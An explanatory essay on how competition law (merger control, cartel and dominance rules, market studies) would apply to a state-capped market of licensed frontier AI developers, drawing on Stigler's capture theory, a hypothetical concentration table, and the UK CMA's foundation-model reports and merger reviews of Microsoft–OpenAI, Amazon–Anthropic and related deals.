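# Competition law and licensed frontier AI developers

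## Competition law, licences and what a cap on developers changes

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, is the law against mergers, agreements and abuses of market power that weaken competition between firms. It rests on the expectation that a seller that overcharges or fails to improve its product will lose customers to another seller, and that if no other seller exists yet, the chance of profit will attract one. That may not happen when a government restricts advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on security grounds, because the new seller might need a permission that it cannot get.

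Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. No country yet caps their number by statute, so claims about a capped market are largely inferred from how competition law treats other firms. States already have some power to grant or refuse these companies permission, and in 2026 the US government reviewed frontier models before their release. For competition purposes, a licence is any state permission that a developer needs, in law or in practice, to train, release or export a frontier model. A licensed incumbent is an established developer that holds such permission while the state keeps others out.

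### The four tools

Merger control is the power to review a deal that gives one firm control or influence over another, and to block it or attach conditions. If the only two supermarkets in a town planned to merge, the authority could forbid the deal or make them sell one of the shops. The main American rule on mergers, Section 7 of the Clayton Act, forbids a company to buy another if the purchase may substantially weaken competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice enforce it, and neither can hold up a deal's closing without a court order, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers. Many acquisitions worth more than $133.9 million require advance notice, but the agencies can also challenge smaller deals and deals that closed years ago. A licence does not by itself exempt a company's mergers from competition law. Banks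 and telecoms companies, which already operate under licences, go through merger review and may also need their own regulator's consent.

The ban on anticompetitive agreements applies when rivals settle between themselves what each should decide alone. Two roofing firms break it, for example, if they agree to take turns submitting the low bid. In the United States the ban is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, and the European Union and Britain have close equivalents. A well-known gap in the ban is that rivals can usually copy each other's prices legally as long as they haven't agreed to. If two petrol stations across the road from each other do this, drivers may pay as much as they would to a cartel. Such copying is easier with three sellers than with ten.

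A firm is dominant when it has enough market power to act largely without regard to rivals and customers. Dominance is lawful unless the firm abuses it. Suppose a company owns the only harbour on an island, runs ferries from it, and refuses a rival ferry a berth. European and British authorities would ask whether that is an abuse of dominance, and American ones whether it is monopolisation under Section 2 of the Sherman Act. European law also lists unfair prices among the possible abuses, although authorities seldom bring such cases, while American law generally lets a lawful monopolist charge what it likes.

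Such cases are also hard to win, because the authority must first prove that the power exists. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, alleging that the company had bought them to protect a monopoly. As Chambers recounts, a federal judge ruled for Meta in November 2025 because the agency had failed to prove a monopoly in social media. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

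In a market study, an authority examines a whole market without accusing anyone. For example, it can demand documents from every company in the petrol trade to find out why prices are higher in one region than another. The authority's options after a study vary widely by country. The FTC can publish what it learns but cannot order a remedy based on a study alone. In Britain, a study can lead to a deeper investigation that can impose remedies. After such an investigation, the Competition Commission ordered the airport operator BAA in 2009 to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its Scottish airports, without finding that BAA had done anything illegal.

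That last power is unusual, because merger control and the two bans apply only when a firm has bought a rival, made an agreement or misused its position. A state imposes a cap on developers, and the firms allowed under it need not have done any of these things.

### How a state can limit who develops frontier AI

The most direct way to limit the number of developers is a statutory licence, which reverses the ordinary presumption that a business may do what no law forbids. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), a law article that opposes licensing, quotes a definition under which a licensed activity is unlawful until the firm that wants to do it has proven otherwise. Approval of new medicines works roughly this way. A statute could also fix the number of licences, as some cities did for taxis, but it would not have to. If testing, security measures and lawyers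 cost enough, only companies with large revenues will apply, and this will limit the number of developers even without a cap in the statute.

Export controls restrict the supply of chips and where a finished model may go. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, often changing which chips are covered, and a developer that cannot buy them will struggle to train a frontier model. This removes foreign rivals but does not affect domestic newcomers. Controls on models themselves apply after training. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule, days before companies had to comply. Under such a rule, a developer may build and sell at home but loses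 the foreign customers who would have helped to pay for its next model.

Under release approval, developers can train models freely but need approval before releasing them. The developer must wait while officials carry out a release review, which is a government examination of a model before it is made available. The wait probably hurts newcomers most, because a start-up with a single product has no income until the review ends, while a company already selling last year's model can live off it for three months. Whether a developer could realistically ignore the review matters more than whether officials call it voluntary.

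### The licence proposal and Stigler's objection

The idea of licensing AI developers came to wide notice on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license AI companies and punish those that did wrong. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, developed the proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model after release, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement, with licences as one option for enforcing the rules.

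Altman was asking for regulation of an industry that his own company led. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the classic economic account of such requests. It argues that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler thought the most valuable thing a state can give established firms is control over entry, which is better than a cash subsidy because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then take a share of it. His examples came from the United States of his day. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Federal control of deposit insurance had cut the rate at which new banks opened by 60 per cent. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers kept falling even though freight grew enormously and more than 5,000 applicants a year sought certificates.

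The example nearest to AI is oil. The US government limited oil imports by quota and defended the quotas on the grounds that the country would need domestic oil in a war. Stigler put the cost to consumers at $5 billion a year or more and thought oilmen themselves would laugh at the defence argument. He pointed out that a tariff would have protected domestic supply just as well, while sending the profits from keeping foreign oil out to the treasury instead of the refiners. He also cited the weight limits that Texas and Louisiana set for lorries. A lorry that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, could carry 7,000 pounds, while one that served a single station could carry 14,000. Damage to the roads cannot explain that difference. The conditions of an AI licence can be examined in the same way. Danger is a more plausible reason for them if they depend on what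 a model can do than if they depend on the age or size of the company.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though it is now the usual name for his idea. Writers on technology have since taken it up. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes platforms that call for regulation and then help to draft it, so that public fears become "private moats". It argues that AI is especially prone to this because it changes fast, regulators know less than the companies do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. In September 2026 the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, gave what he called a personal opinion that AI companies that ask for regulation together with an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy 2026,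 *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

Stigler's "as a rule" goes too far. An essay in ProMarket for the article's fiftieth anniversary notes that the United States dismantled much of its control of airlines and trucking within about a decade, which is odd if those industries controlled their regulators. It adds that the 1970s also produced many consumer and environmental laws that few businesses had asked for. The essay also faults Stigler for writing of "the industry" as if it had one interest. Stigler's own figures suggest that small firms may do rather well once they are inside a regulated industry. The smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8 per cent, because small firms carry more weight in politics than in the market.

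The more important reply is that a rule can benefit incumbents and still be right. The economist Sam Peltzman, discussed in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), gives the approval of new drugs as an example. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and big companies bear the cost more easily than small ones, but the rule may still do good on balance. The case for such a trade-off could be strong for AI. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) observes that future systems might cause wide-ranging and perhaps irreversible harm, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists safety and national security among the matters where market incentives alone may leave out the wider social cost. Stigler's theory is a good reason to examine a licence's detailed terms, but it does not show that the danger is invented.

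The motive for a cap on developers matters less in competition law than one might expect, because customers face the same few sellers whatever the reason for it.

### Why entry matters so much

Competition law tolerates a good deal of market power because that power usually fades. Frank Easterbrook argued in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) that a court that wrongly condemns a useful practice may destroy it for good, whereas the damage from wrongly excusing a harmful one shrinks over time because monopoly prices attract entrants. American courts have accepted this argument and are cautious about condemning what a single firm does. If the state forbids entry, however, a monopoly that a court has wrongly excused persists because no new firm can compete with it.

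Entry has a more formal role in merger cases, where the merging companies sometimes argue that any price rise would bring in new rivals. Under the test in the Department of Justice's *Rebuttal Evidence Showing That No Substantial Lessening of Competition Is Threatened*, the agencies accept this argument only if entry would be timely, likely and sufficient. It must come before customers feel the loss of competition, and the newcomer must at least match the scale and staying power of one of the merging firms. The evidence normally comes from entrepreneurs who have entered the market before or are preparing to. In a capped market, entry would depend on the licensing authority, so the merging firms would have to show that officials were about to license another developer of comparable size, which seems hard to prove.

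A cap can also make a monopolisation case easier to prove. A large market share is weak evidence of monopoly power if rivals can enter freely, so the plaintiff has to prove barriers to entry, which economists for each side often dispute. A licence that newcomers cannot get is about as clear a barrier as a court will see. The plaintiff would still need to prove misconduct.

### An invented market of five developers

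The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the usual measure of market concentration, can help show how large the effect of a cap could be. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) defines it as the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage market shares. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The index approaches zero when many small firms share a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it.

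In a hypothetical market with five developers, A to E, the state introduces a licence, and D and E fail to get one. Their customers move to the other three in proportion to size, so each remaining developer's share grows by a third.

| Developer | Share before (%) | Squared | Share after (%) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 900 | 40 | 1,600 |
| B | 25 | 625 | 33.3 | 1,111 |
| C | 20 | 400 | 26.7 | 711 |
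| D | 15 | 225 | none | 0 |
| E | 10 | 100 | none | 0 |
| Index | | 2,250 | | about 3,420 |

The index has risen by about 1,170 points. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a much smaller rise is enough for the agencies to presume a merger unlawful. They do so if the merger raises the index by more than 100 points and either the index ends above 1,800 or the merged firm has over 30 per cent of the market. A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* to the index, so if A bought C the index would rise by 2 × 30 × 20, or 1,200 points, almost the same as the rise the licence caused. Even a merger between D and E, the two smallest firms, would add 300 points and be presumed unlawful.

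These thresholds come from the December 2023 guidelines, which the FTC confirmed in February 2025 were still in effect. Chambers wrote in July 2026 that they continued to shape merger review. The 2010 guidelines set the limits at 2,500 and 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), and the invented licence would have exceeded those too. The companies can rebut the presumption with evidence, but the further a merger goes past the thresholds, the stronger that evidence has to be.

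When a licence produces the same market, nobody has to rebut anything, because Section 7 covers acquisitions and nobody has acquired D or E. The legislators or officials who designed the licence may consider the lost competition, but merger law does not require them to.

The result hardly depends on where the customers go. The index is lowest when all firms have equal shares, at 10,000 divided by the number of firms. That minimum is 3,333 for three firms, 2,000 for five and 1,667 for six. A cap at five or fewer therefore keeps a market above the 1,800 line, however evenly the licence holders divide it. Merger control becomes stricter for them as a result, since almost any deal between two sizeable licensed developers would meet the presumption.

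In a real market, someone would have to decide whether to measure shares by revenue, users or computing power, and whether to count models that anyone can download as part of the same market. The Meta case shows how an authority can lose on such questions. The index also doesn't measure safety. If D and E were about to release something dangerous, the benefit of excluding them could far outweigh the loss of competition. Still, the comparison shows that a licence can change a market as much as a merger that the agencies would go to court to stop.

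The cap could also make some later mergers easier to defend. If D were refused a licence, it might offer to sell itself to A. American law allows a defence for buying a failing firm, and the Department of Justice describes three requirements: the firm faces a grave probability of failure, it has little or no prospect of reorganising, and no other buyer is available. The refusal of a licence would help considerably to establish the first two. The third would be harder to show, since B, C or a company that only wanted D's chips might make an offer, and the agencies treat any bid above liquidation value as a reasonable alternative. However, only a licence holder could use D's models for their original purpose.

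With the licence in force, A, B and C might fix prices or divide the customers between them. They might refuse to supply businesses that build products on their models. Each might also charge more, or improve its models more slowly, because its customers have few alternatives. Price-fixing is an offence anywhere, unless the firms can claim immunity, a rule that takes conduct outside competition law because the state regulates, requires or permits it. Refusing to supply might be an offence, depending on the country and the facts. Charging more is probably not an offence in the United States.

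## The CMA's reports on foundation models

In May 2023 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began a review of foundation models, large AI models that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. It wanted to find out early in the industry's development where competition might fail. It published its first report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), that September. In April 2024 it published a short statement of its concerns, *AI Foundation Models Update paper* (2024), and a longer account of the evidence, *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024). Together the reports describe what a newcomer needs to enter the market, which makes it easier to see what a licence would add to those requirements.

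For its first report, the CMA consulted more than 70 developers, businesses that use models, consumer and industry groups, and academics. It then met over 30 of these or similar parties for feedback, held a workshop for 45 people from universities and civil society, and spoke to about 20 more parties in early 2024. Much of the evidence therefore comes from companies with a stake in the market. The CMA could not find the usage or revenue figures needed to show who led the market, and it did not try to define the market legally, as a dominance case would require.

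### What a newcomer needs

The CMA divided the industry into inputs (computing power, data and expertise), model development, and the products that use the models. In 2024 it added hardware to the inputs and made model release a separate stage, partly because Amazon, Microsoft and Google had launched platforms where customers could choose among models from many developers.

Computing power was the most obvious obstacle. Training Meta's largest LLaMA model took an estimated $4 million of computing, and OpenAI reportedly spent over $100 million to develop GPT-4. Frontier models have become far more expensive since. Most developers could not afford their own data centres, so they rented computing power from cloud providers to train and run their models. A developer could pay the listed price, with no guarantee that chips would be available. It could commit for one or three years, often after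 waiting six to nine months. Or it could become the cloud provider's partner, which brought lower prices and higher priority for chips. Some developers told the CMA that a partnership was "critically important", but only a few firms had one.

Data was cheaper but seemed likely to become scarce. Developers trained mostly on text from the public web, and the CMA cited research suggesting that they might exhaust the high-quality text within three years. The owner of a search engine has an advantage because websites that block other crawlers let its crawler in so that they appear in search results. One respondent put the cost of cleaning ordinary web data to a comparable standard at tens of millions of dollars. By April 2024 developers were buying rights from publishers and training partly on text that other models had generated. The CMA thought that generated text might ease the shortage for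 some purposes.

People who can train a large model are hard to hire because most of them learned how at companies that already do it. Industry hired 65 per cent of new AI PhDs in 2021, up from 41 per cent in 2011, and OpenAI reportedly offered Google's researchers pay packages worth $10 million. A cap on the number of developers would probably make hiring harder, since engineers could learn to train these models only at a licensed company.

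Capital was less of a problem. The French start-up Mistral raised $113 million when it was four weeks old. Investors might have hesitated if Mistral had first needed a licence that it might not get.

Despite these obstacles, the number of known foundation models rose from about 160 in August 2023 to over 330 in March 2024. These totals overstate the competition, because many of the models were experiments that would never earn money, and Google alone had made 38 of the first 160.

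Building on somebody else's model cost much less. The CMA quoted estimates by Boston Consulting Group for three ways of getting a model:

| What the business does | Estimated cost, March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Creates a new, cutting-edge model | $50–90 million or more |
| Adapts an existing model with complex data of its own | $1–10 million or more |
| Adapts an existing model to a related task | $10,000–100,000 |

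One group of researchers turned LLaMA into a chatbot called Vicuna for only about $300, which was possible because Meta had given researchers access to the model's weights. The CMA noted that models built this way would stay competitive only if developers kept releasing the weights of good models. A licensing authority worried about misuse might well forbid such releases for frontier models.

### The three risks of 2024

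In 2023 the CMA described good and bad outcomes without predicting either. By April 2024 it was concerned that the industry was heading for a bad outcome because of the growing presence of Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which already had market power elsewhere. These firms had a motive to shape the new market because AI threatened their existing businesses, and they could do so through their control of inputs and customers.

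One risk was that companies controlling key inputs would withhold them. A cloud provider with its own model could refuse chips to a start-up with a better one. It might do this to protect its own model, or a search engine or office software that the start-up's customers would otherwise abandon.

The CMA was also concerned that the same companies would use their hold on customers to influence which AI products those customers chose. Microsoft was building its Copilot assistant, which runs partly on OpenAI's models, into Windows, Office and Bing. The CMA accepted that this could benefit users, but someone who finds an assistant already in Word may never try a rival's.

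The remaining risk was that partnerships would reinforce both kinds of power. The CMA found that the five companies and Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, had formed more than 90 partnerships with other AI businesses since 2019. Most did not appear to involve a stake of 50 per cent or more, and the CMA suspected that the parties had structured some of them to avoid merger control. It was already examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

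The CMA drew its figure of 90 from public sources and included anything that either company called a partnership or collaboration, so a deal to supply training data could count alongside an investment of billions. The figure is good evidence that the industry is closely connected but weak evidence of harm. The CMA thought that partnerships might be essential to the success of independent developers. But other authorities shared its general worry. According to JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024), the European Commission, the US Department of Justice and the FTC joined it that July in a statement on competition in AI that echoed its findings.

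### Barriers that the state creates

All three risks concern what companies do. The CMA said little about barriers the state might create. In the 2023 report's chapter on regulation, it warned that overly burdensome regulation could lead to concentration and become "a significant barrier to entry in its own right". It did not work out which rules would have these effects, or how a licence for developers might favour large firms. It wanted regulation to be proportionate and aimed at identified risks.

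In a short passage in the same chapter, the CMA accepted that competition might not produce enough investment in safety and that wider regulation might be necessary. It also noted that open-source models, which anyone can download, put competitive pressure on the leading companies but are easier for criminals to use. It left the balance between the two to future regulation. That was reasonable in 2023, when the British government planned to rely on existing regulators and had no plans for a licence, but it means the reports offer no method for weighing lost competition against a gain in safety.

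### The principles in a capped market

The CMA responded mainly by urging companies to follow a set of principles that had no legal force. Bird & Bird's *Guiding the development of AI* lists the seven principles from 2023: accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency. The 2024 papers kept six, dropping flexibility as a separate principle and putting the freedom to switch between models under choice. The CMA also used the principles to address partnerships, which in its view should not shield companies from competition.

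The CMA did not write these principles for a market in which the state sets the number of developers, and some would work better there than others.

*Access* means that developers can get computing power, data and expertise without undue restriction. This presupposes free entry, because chips are of little use to a company that is not allowed to train a frontier model. The principle would still protect a licensed developer that rents computing power from a licensed rival, and unlicensed companies that make smaller models. But the scarce input in a capped market would be the frontier model itself, so the principle would have to cover the businesses that need to buy it.

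The *diversity* principle requires a sustained range of models and business models, including open-source ones. It depends even more on new developers entering the market. Three licences allow at most three frontier developers, and a licence issued for security reasons might well rule out open release. The principle would then make more sense as advice to the licensing authority, which could avoid giving every licence to a company that also owns a cloud business.

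*Choice* would still apply and would probably matter more. If customers can easily move their data and software from developer A to developer B, A has some reason to keep its prices down even though no newcomer can threaten it. But switching achieves little if A, B and C all charge about the same.

*Fair dealing* forbids anticompetitive bundling, tying and self-preferencing, and it would apply whether the market had three sellers or thirty. For instance, a licensed developer that also sold legal software should not give rival software firms a worse version of its model. But the CMA's broader hope that the best products will win depends on new companies being able to enter the market, since the best product might come from a company without a licence.

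*Transparency* and *accountability* concern what users know about a model and who answers for its faults. They need no particular number of sellers.

The 2023 report sets a further condition, outside its list of principles, that successful early developers should face "an ongoing competitive constraint from new entrants", so that a head start does not become permanent. Conduct rules for licensed incumbents cannot create that constraint.

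### Strategic market status

When the first report came out, the CMA could punish a dominant company for abuse or impose remedies after a market investigation. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 added a power, in force since January 2025, to write rules for a particular company in advance. The CMA must first give the company "strategic market status" in a digital activity, such as search. This requires substantial and entrenched market power, a position of strategic significance, and a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The status lasts five years, and the CMA can give it without showing that the company has done anything wrong.

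The CMA can then impose conduct requirements, such as obliging the company to trade on fair and reasonable terms or stopping it from favouring its own products. Fines for breaching these requirements can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. The CMA can also make larger interventions, including a structural remedy (an order to sell or separate a business).

The CMA's power to designate firms is fairly well suited to dealing with licensed incumbents. If developer A, with 40 per cent of the invented market described earlier, doubled the price of its model for software firms that had no other supplier, American law would probably allow it. In Britain, the CMA could designate A and require fair terms. It would have to show that A's power was entrenched, looking at least five years ahead. A's natural defence is that AI changes too quickly for any lead to last, but this is less persuasive if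 licensing keeps newcomers out. If three evenly matched developers kept overtaking one another, however, the CMA could find it hard to show that any one of them had substantial power. It also could not issue a licence to developer D, only recommend that the government do so.

The CMA predicted in 2023 that foundation models would be relevant to which companies it designated under the new regime, particularly where the models were part of more established activities. That is roughly what happened, as AI features inside search came under the regime before any stand-alone assistant did. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search, where it handled over 90 per cent of British queries, and then designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. The search designation covers the AI-written summaries in Google's results and its conversational search mode, but not the Gemini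 assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. In January 2026 the CMA proposed that publishers should be able to keep their material out of Google's AI summaries.

In 2024 the CMA cited its cloud market investigation as one of its responses to the risk over computing power. When the investigation ended in July 2025, the investigating group found that competition in cloud services was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending, and fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider in a year. The group recommended that the CMA open strategic market status investigations into both companies early in 2026, but did not order remedies itself. Those investigations would matter to AI developers even without a cap, since so many of them rent computing power from Amazon and Microsoft.

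Meanwhile the government had told the CMA to pay more attention to growth. In January 2025 ministers replaced its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, at first on an interim basis. In May they issued a "strategic steer", a formal statement of what the government wants from the regulator. They asked the CMA to support growth and investment, to use its digital powers flexibly and proportionately, and to consider whether action by foreign authorities made its own unnecessary.

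The steer does not bind the CMA, which designated Apple and Google after receiving it, so it is hard to tell how much the steer has changed. It probably has the most influence over cases the CMA never opens, because the Act lets the CMA decide which companies to investigate and when. AI developers are obvious candidates to be spared investigation, since the British government wants their data centres and research offices.

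## British merger reviews of Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and three other deals

Between December 2023 and March 2025 the CMA used merger law to examine five deals between large technology companies and AI developers. Three were Microsoft's, with OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection. The other two were investments in Anthropic by Amazon and by Alphabet, Google's parent company. The CMA decided that it had no power to review four of the five deals, so it never ruled on whether those four harmed competition. It reviewed and cleared the fifth, Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

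### When the CMA can review a deal

The CMA must establish that a deal is a "relevant merger situation" before it can assess the deal's effect on competition. Two businesses must have come under common ownership or control, and the deal must pass a size test. If the deal is already complete, the CMA must also act within four months of its completion or of the main facts becoming public, whichever is later. Companies generally don't have to notify the CMA of a merger, so it has a team that looks for deals worth examining.

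The law recognises three levels of control. Suppose a flour company holds shares in a chain of bakeries:

- It has *material influence* if it can affect the chain's policy, meaning its strategy and how it behaves in the market. A large minority stake might be enough, and so might being the only mill that can supply it.
- It has *control in fact* if it can decide that policy without holding most of the votes, perhaps because the other shareholders rarely vote.
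- It has *control in law* if it owns a controlling interest, normally more than half the votes.

Material influence is a low bar by international standards. In 2008 the British government ordered the broadcaster BSkyB to cut its 17.9 per cent stake in its rival ITV to below 7.5 per cent, after the Competition Commission found that the stake gave BSkyB material influence and harmed competition.

A gain in influence counts as a new merger only if it takes a company from one level to the next. If the flour company already has material influence over the bakeries, it can gain much more without creating a new merger for the CMA to review, as long as it does not gain the power to decide their policy.

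When the CMA took up these cases, a deal met the size test if the company being acquired had a UK turnover above £70 million, a threshold that rose to £100 million in January 2025. A deal also met the test if the two companies together supplied at least 25 per cent of some product or service in the UK and the deal increased that share. The CMA has a lot of freedom in choosing the product or service, but the two companies must overlap in it.

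### What Microsoft and OpenAI agreed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the non-profit, that capped investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, more in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. By then it had invested a total of $13 billion and was the largest investor.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) reports that Microsoft's investment gave it few formal powers over how OpenAI was run. Microsoft's voting rights covered little beyond the usual protections for a financial investor, and it could not appoint a director. The earlier agreements had let it appoint one to the non-profit's board, but it never did.

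Microsoft's commercial rights were much stronger. OpenAI had to get all its computing power from Microsoft and host its models only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, except for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most work. OpenAI could still use the technology itself. Each company received a share of the other's revenue from the technology, and OpenAI accepted several restrictions on how it could sell its own models.

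The CMA had two earlier chances to examine the partnership. It did not investigate in 2019 because the industry was young and OpenAI was selling nothing in Britain. That decision is easy to understand, since few people expected ChatGPT. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note on the new agreement, and the CMA again decided against an inquiry. It thought that Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and that the new terms did not change this. By then the deadline for reviewing the original influence had passed, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft gained actual control.

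### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him to run a new AI laboratory. On 20 November most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, and Microsoft confirmed the next morning that it would hire any who came. By that evening OpenAI had reinstated Altman and announced a largely new board.

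These events suggested that Microsoft might be able to decide who ran OpenAI, whatever the terms of their contracts. On 8 December the CMA invited comments on whether Microsoft's control had increased. It was worried that Microsoft could restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, which were widely regarded as the best available. Without access to them, rival cloud providers and companies whose office software competed with Word and Excel might lose customers. Microsoft and OpenAI also competed directly in models and chatbots.

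After reviewing internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's board had dismissed him for reasons unconnected with Microsoft and had given it less than an hour's notice. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's job offers, but the staff organised their own petition, and their threat to resign also mattered. Microsoft had a say in the new board only through Altman, and the CMA did not find its role decisive.

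That seems a fair reading of the crisis. Microsoft learned of the dismissal within an hour of the public, which would not have happened if it had controlled OpenAI. But the staff's threat was credible partly because Microsoft could hire hundreds of them at once and already had a licence to the technology they worked on, an offer few other companies could have made.

### Influence or control

As well as the crisis, the CMA examined how the partnership had worked since before the 2023 agreement, looking at Microsoft's funding, its supply of computing power and its rights over OpenAI's technology.

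As OpenAI's largest funder, Microsoft had regular contact with its senior managers, and the CMA saw instances where Microsoft used that position to exert "considerable influence". But OpenAI was becoming less dependent on Microsoft's money. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Microsoft, Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia. Its board had also grown from four members to ten, nearly all independent.

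Microsoft had more influence over OpenAI through its supply of computing power. OpenAI's needs were growing rapidly, and for years it could buy computing power only from Microsoft. The CMA found that this let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI. The exclusivity had also affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds.

The evidence on OpenAI's freedom to make deals was mixed. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company built its product on OpenAI's public service instead. Apple approached OpenAI at about the same time, and Microsoft eventually seemed content for the two to make a deal. OpenAI also launched a business version of ChatGPT that competed for Microsoft's customers, and connected ChatGPT to Google Drive.

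Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong this evidence was, because the CMA removed many details from the published decision at the companies' request. For instance, the decision refers to "numerous instances" relating to Microsoft's consent rights but leaves out what Microsoft did.

The companies' positions shifted during the inquiry. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence. In September 2024 it instead described Microsoft's position over five critical inputs and how Microsoft had used it. OpenAI wanted to restructure at the time and believed Microsoft was using that plan to gain influence, so it had a reason to stress Microsoft's power. Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence since 2019. The acknowledgement probably did Microsoft no harm, since the CMA could no longer act on influence that old, and it meant that only a finding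 of control could bring the partnership under review.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not decide its commercial policy. It admitted that there was no "bright line" between material influence and the power to decide policy.

### The new computing terms

On 21 January 2025, more than a year into the inquiry, Microsoft announced that it was giving up part of its exclusivity. Microsoft would have a right of first refusal when OpenAI wanted new computing power, and OpenAI could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft did not supply. OpenAI could also build capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. The same day, OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres.

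Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, which other businesses use to build on OpenAI's models. The CMA called the limits on OpenAI's new freedom "important" but still gave the change special weight because it made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft.

The timing mattered because the CMA was assessing whether Microsoft *currently* controlled OpenAI. It did not decide whether Microsoft would have had control under the old terms. Companies can therefore loosen a partnership during a CMA review and be judged on the looser terms. This may be good for competition, but the CMA did not make the new terms binding, as it can with promises it accepts in a merger case.

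The CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), dates the formal launch to 4 March 2025 and the decision to 5 March. The CMA had already worked on the case for almost fifteen months. The statutory limit of 40 working days for a first review starts only at the launch, so the CMA had no deadline before then.

The CMA also stated that its lack of jurisdiction "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise" from the partnership. It had not estimated market shares or assessed whether Microsoft would gain by cutting off rivals, because it never reached those questions. The decision is therefore not proof that the partnership was good for competition, or even neutral.

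### Was the CMA right?

Foxglove, a British campaign group that often takes technology companies to court, thought politics had decided the case. Its co-executive director, Rosa Curling, pointed out that the CMA had gone over a year without a decision, then dropped the case within weeks of ministers appointing a former Amazon executive as its chair. She took this as a sign that the technology companies had persuaded the government to weaken its regulator.

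There is no public evidence that Doug Gurr influenced the decision. The suspicion is understandable, since the decision came six weeks after his appointment and the government was openly asking for more attention to growth. But the CMA had dropped three of the other four cases and cleared the fourth before he arrived, and the new computing terms are a good alternative explanation for the timing. Foxglove also objected that the CMA had found the partnership to be fine, but the CMA had expressly made no such finding.

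A better criticism is that the CMA acted too late. It declined to investigate in 2019 and again in early 2023, so it could no longer use the easier test of material influence and had to meet a harder one. It then spent more than a year on the case without obtaining any lasting commitment.

The argument for the decision is that the statute lets the CMA review a partnership only if it involves a change of control, however important the partnership is. OpenAI had raised billions from other investors, competed with Microsoft, its largest shareholder, and negotiated its way out of an exclusive contract, so it was not obviously under Microsoft's control. If the CMA had stretched the meaning of control to cover OpenAI, Microsoft could have appealed with a fair chance of winning. The finding is also consistent with OpenAI's agreement in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of computing power from Amazon,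 Microsoft's main cloud rival, although Microsoft had by then given up its right of first refusal.

### The other four deals

| Deal | Decision | What it turned on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | May 2024 | Influence | No material influence |
| Microsoft–Inflection | September 2024 | Effect on competition | A merger, but cleared |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Size | Too small to review |
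| Alphabet–Anthropic | November 2024 | Influence | No material influence |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | Control | Influence since 2019, but no control |

Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic through loans that could convert into non-voting shares. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) reports that Amazon also became Anthropic's main cloud provider and gained the right to be consulted on significant business issues, while Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's chips and offer its models on Amazon's platform. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* states that Anthropic also had to tell Amazon first if anyone might take control of it, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer.

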